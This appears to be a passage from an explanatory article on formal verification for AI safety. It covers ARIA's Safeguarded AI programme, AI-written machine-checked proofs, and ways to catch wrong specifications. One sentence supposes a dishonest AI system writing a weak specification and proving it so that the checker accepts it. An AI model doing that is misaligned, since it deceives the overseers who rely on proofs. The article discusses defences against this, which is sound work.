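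Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on this approach since 2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme. The programme originally aimed to demonstrate mathematical guarantees in critical industries and build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind verified "gatekeepers". ARIA (2025) announced a change of direction because general AI models had improved faster than expected. *Safeguarded AI* (2026), by programme director Nora Ammann, reports that the programme moved £18 million from training specialised models to building proof tools, and that its applications now start with cybersecurity. Ammann also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before.

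Ammann chose cybersecurity because the need is urgent and an earlier American programme set an encouraging precedent. In that programme, verified software, including the seL4 kernel, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems such as a crewed helicopter.

### When proofs become cheap

AI systems can now write long machine-checked proofs. Nobody has to trust the system that wrote a proof, because a separate program checks every step. Dalrymple and colleagues note that this program can be just a few hundred lines long.

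AI systems that write proofs could remove some of the limits on earlier work. Bremner and colleagues verified a choice between only three tasks, although their robot chose between five. An AI system could instead prove that any finite list of tasks with no ties or cycles has a best task, which would cover all five. It could also redo a hospital's proofs every time the hospital changed a rule, which would be far too expensive if people had to write them.

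But an AI system can also prove the wrong statement. It could have proved Bremner and colleagues' misprinted formula, whose "if" condition never holds, and the checker would have accepted the proof. Ammann observes that as proofs get easier, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". A sound checker rejects invalid proofs, but a careless or dishonest AI system can still write a weak specification and prove it.

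Proofs that take little effort to produce can help people find such mistakes. An engineer could ask an AI system to prove that the "if" condition can sometimes hold, which would have exposed the faulty formula. The engineer could also reverse a comparison in the robot's code and check that the safety proof now fails. If the proof still succeeds, the specification is too weak.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using AI systems to find cases where two candidate specifications differ. For penicillin, an engineer could ask whether the lenient and strict rules always give the same answer. The system would return a counterexample like Ben, who has a prescription and no allergy record. A nurse could then say what should happen to him without reading any logic. This method would not reveal the missing word for contamination, because both rules omit it.

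People still have to establish that a proof applies to the particular machine they are assessing. Ammann lists this as an open problem for anyone who receives a proof from another organisation, such as a regulator who gets one from a manufacturer. People also have to test the world model against real conditions, for example by lighting test fires under smoke detectors and timing how long residents take to leave. If a smart home's only detector misses one fire in a hundred, the house will fail to order an evacuation in at least one fire in a hundred, whatever its makers have proved.
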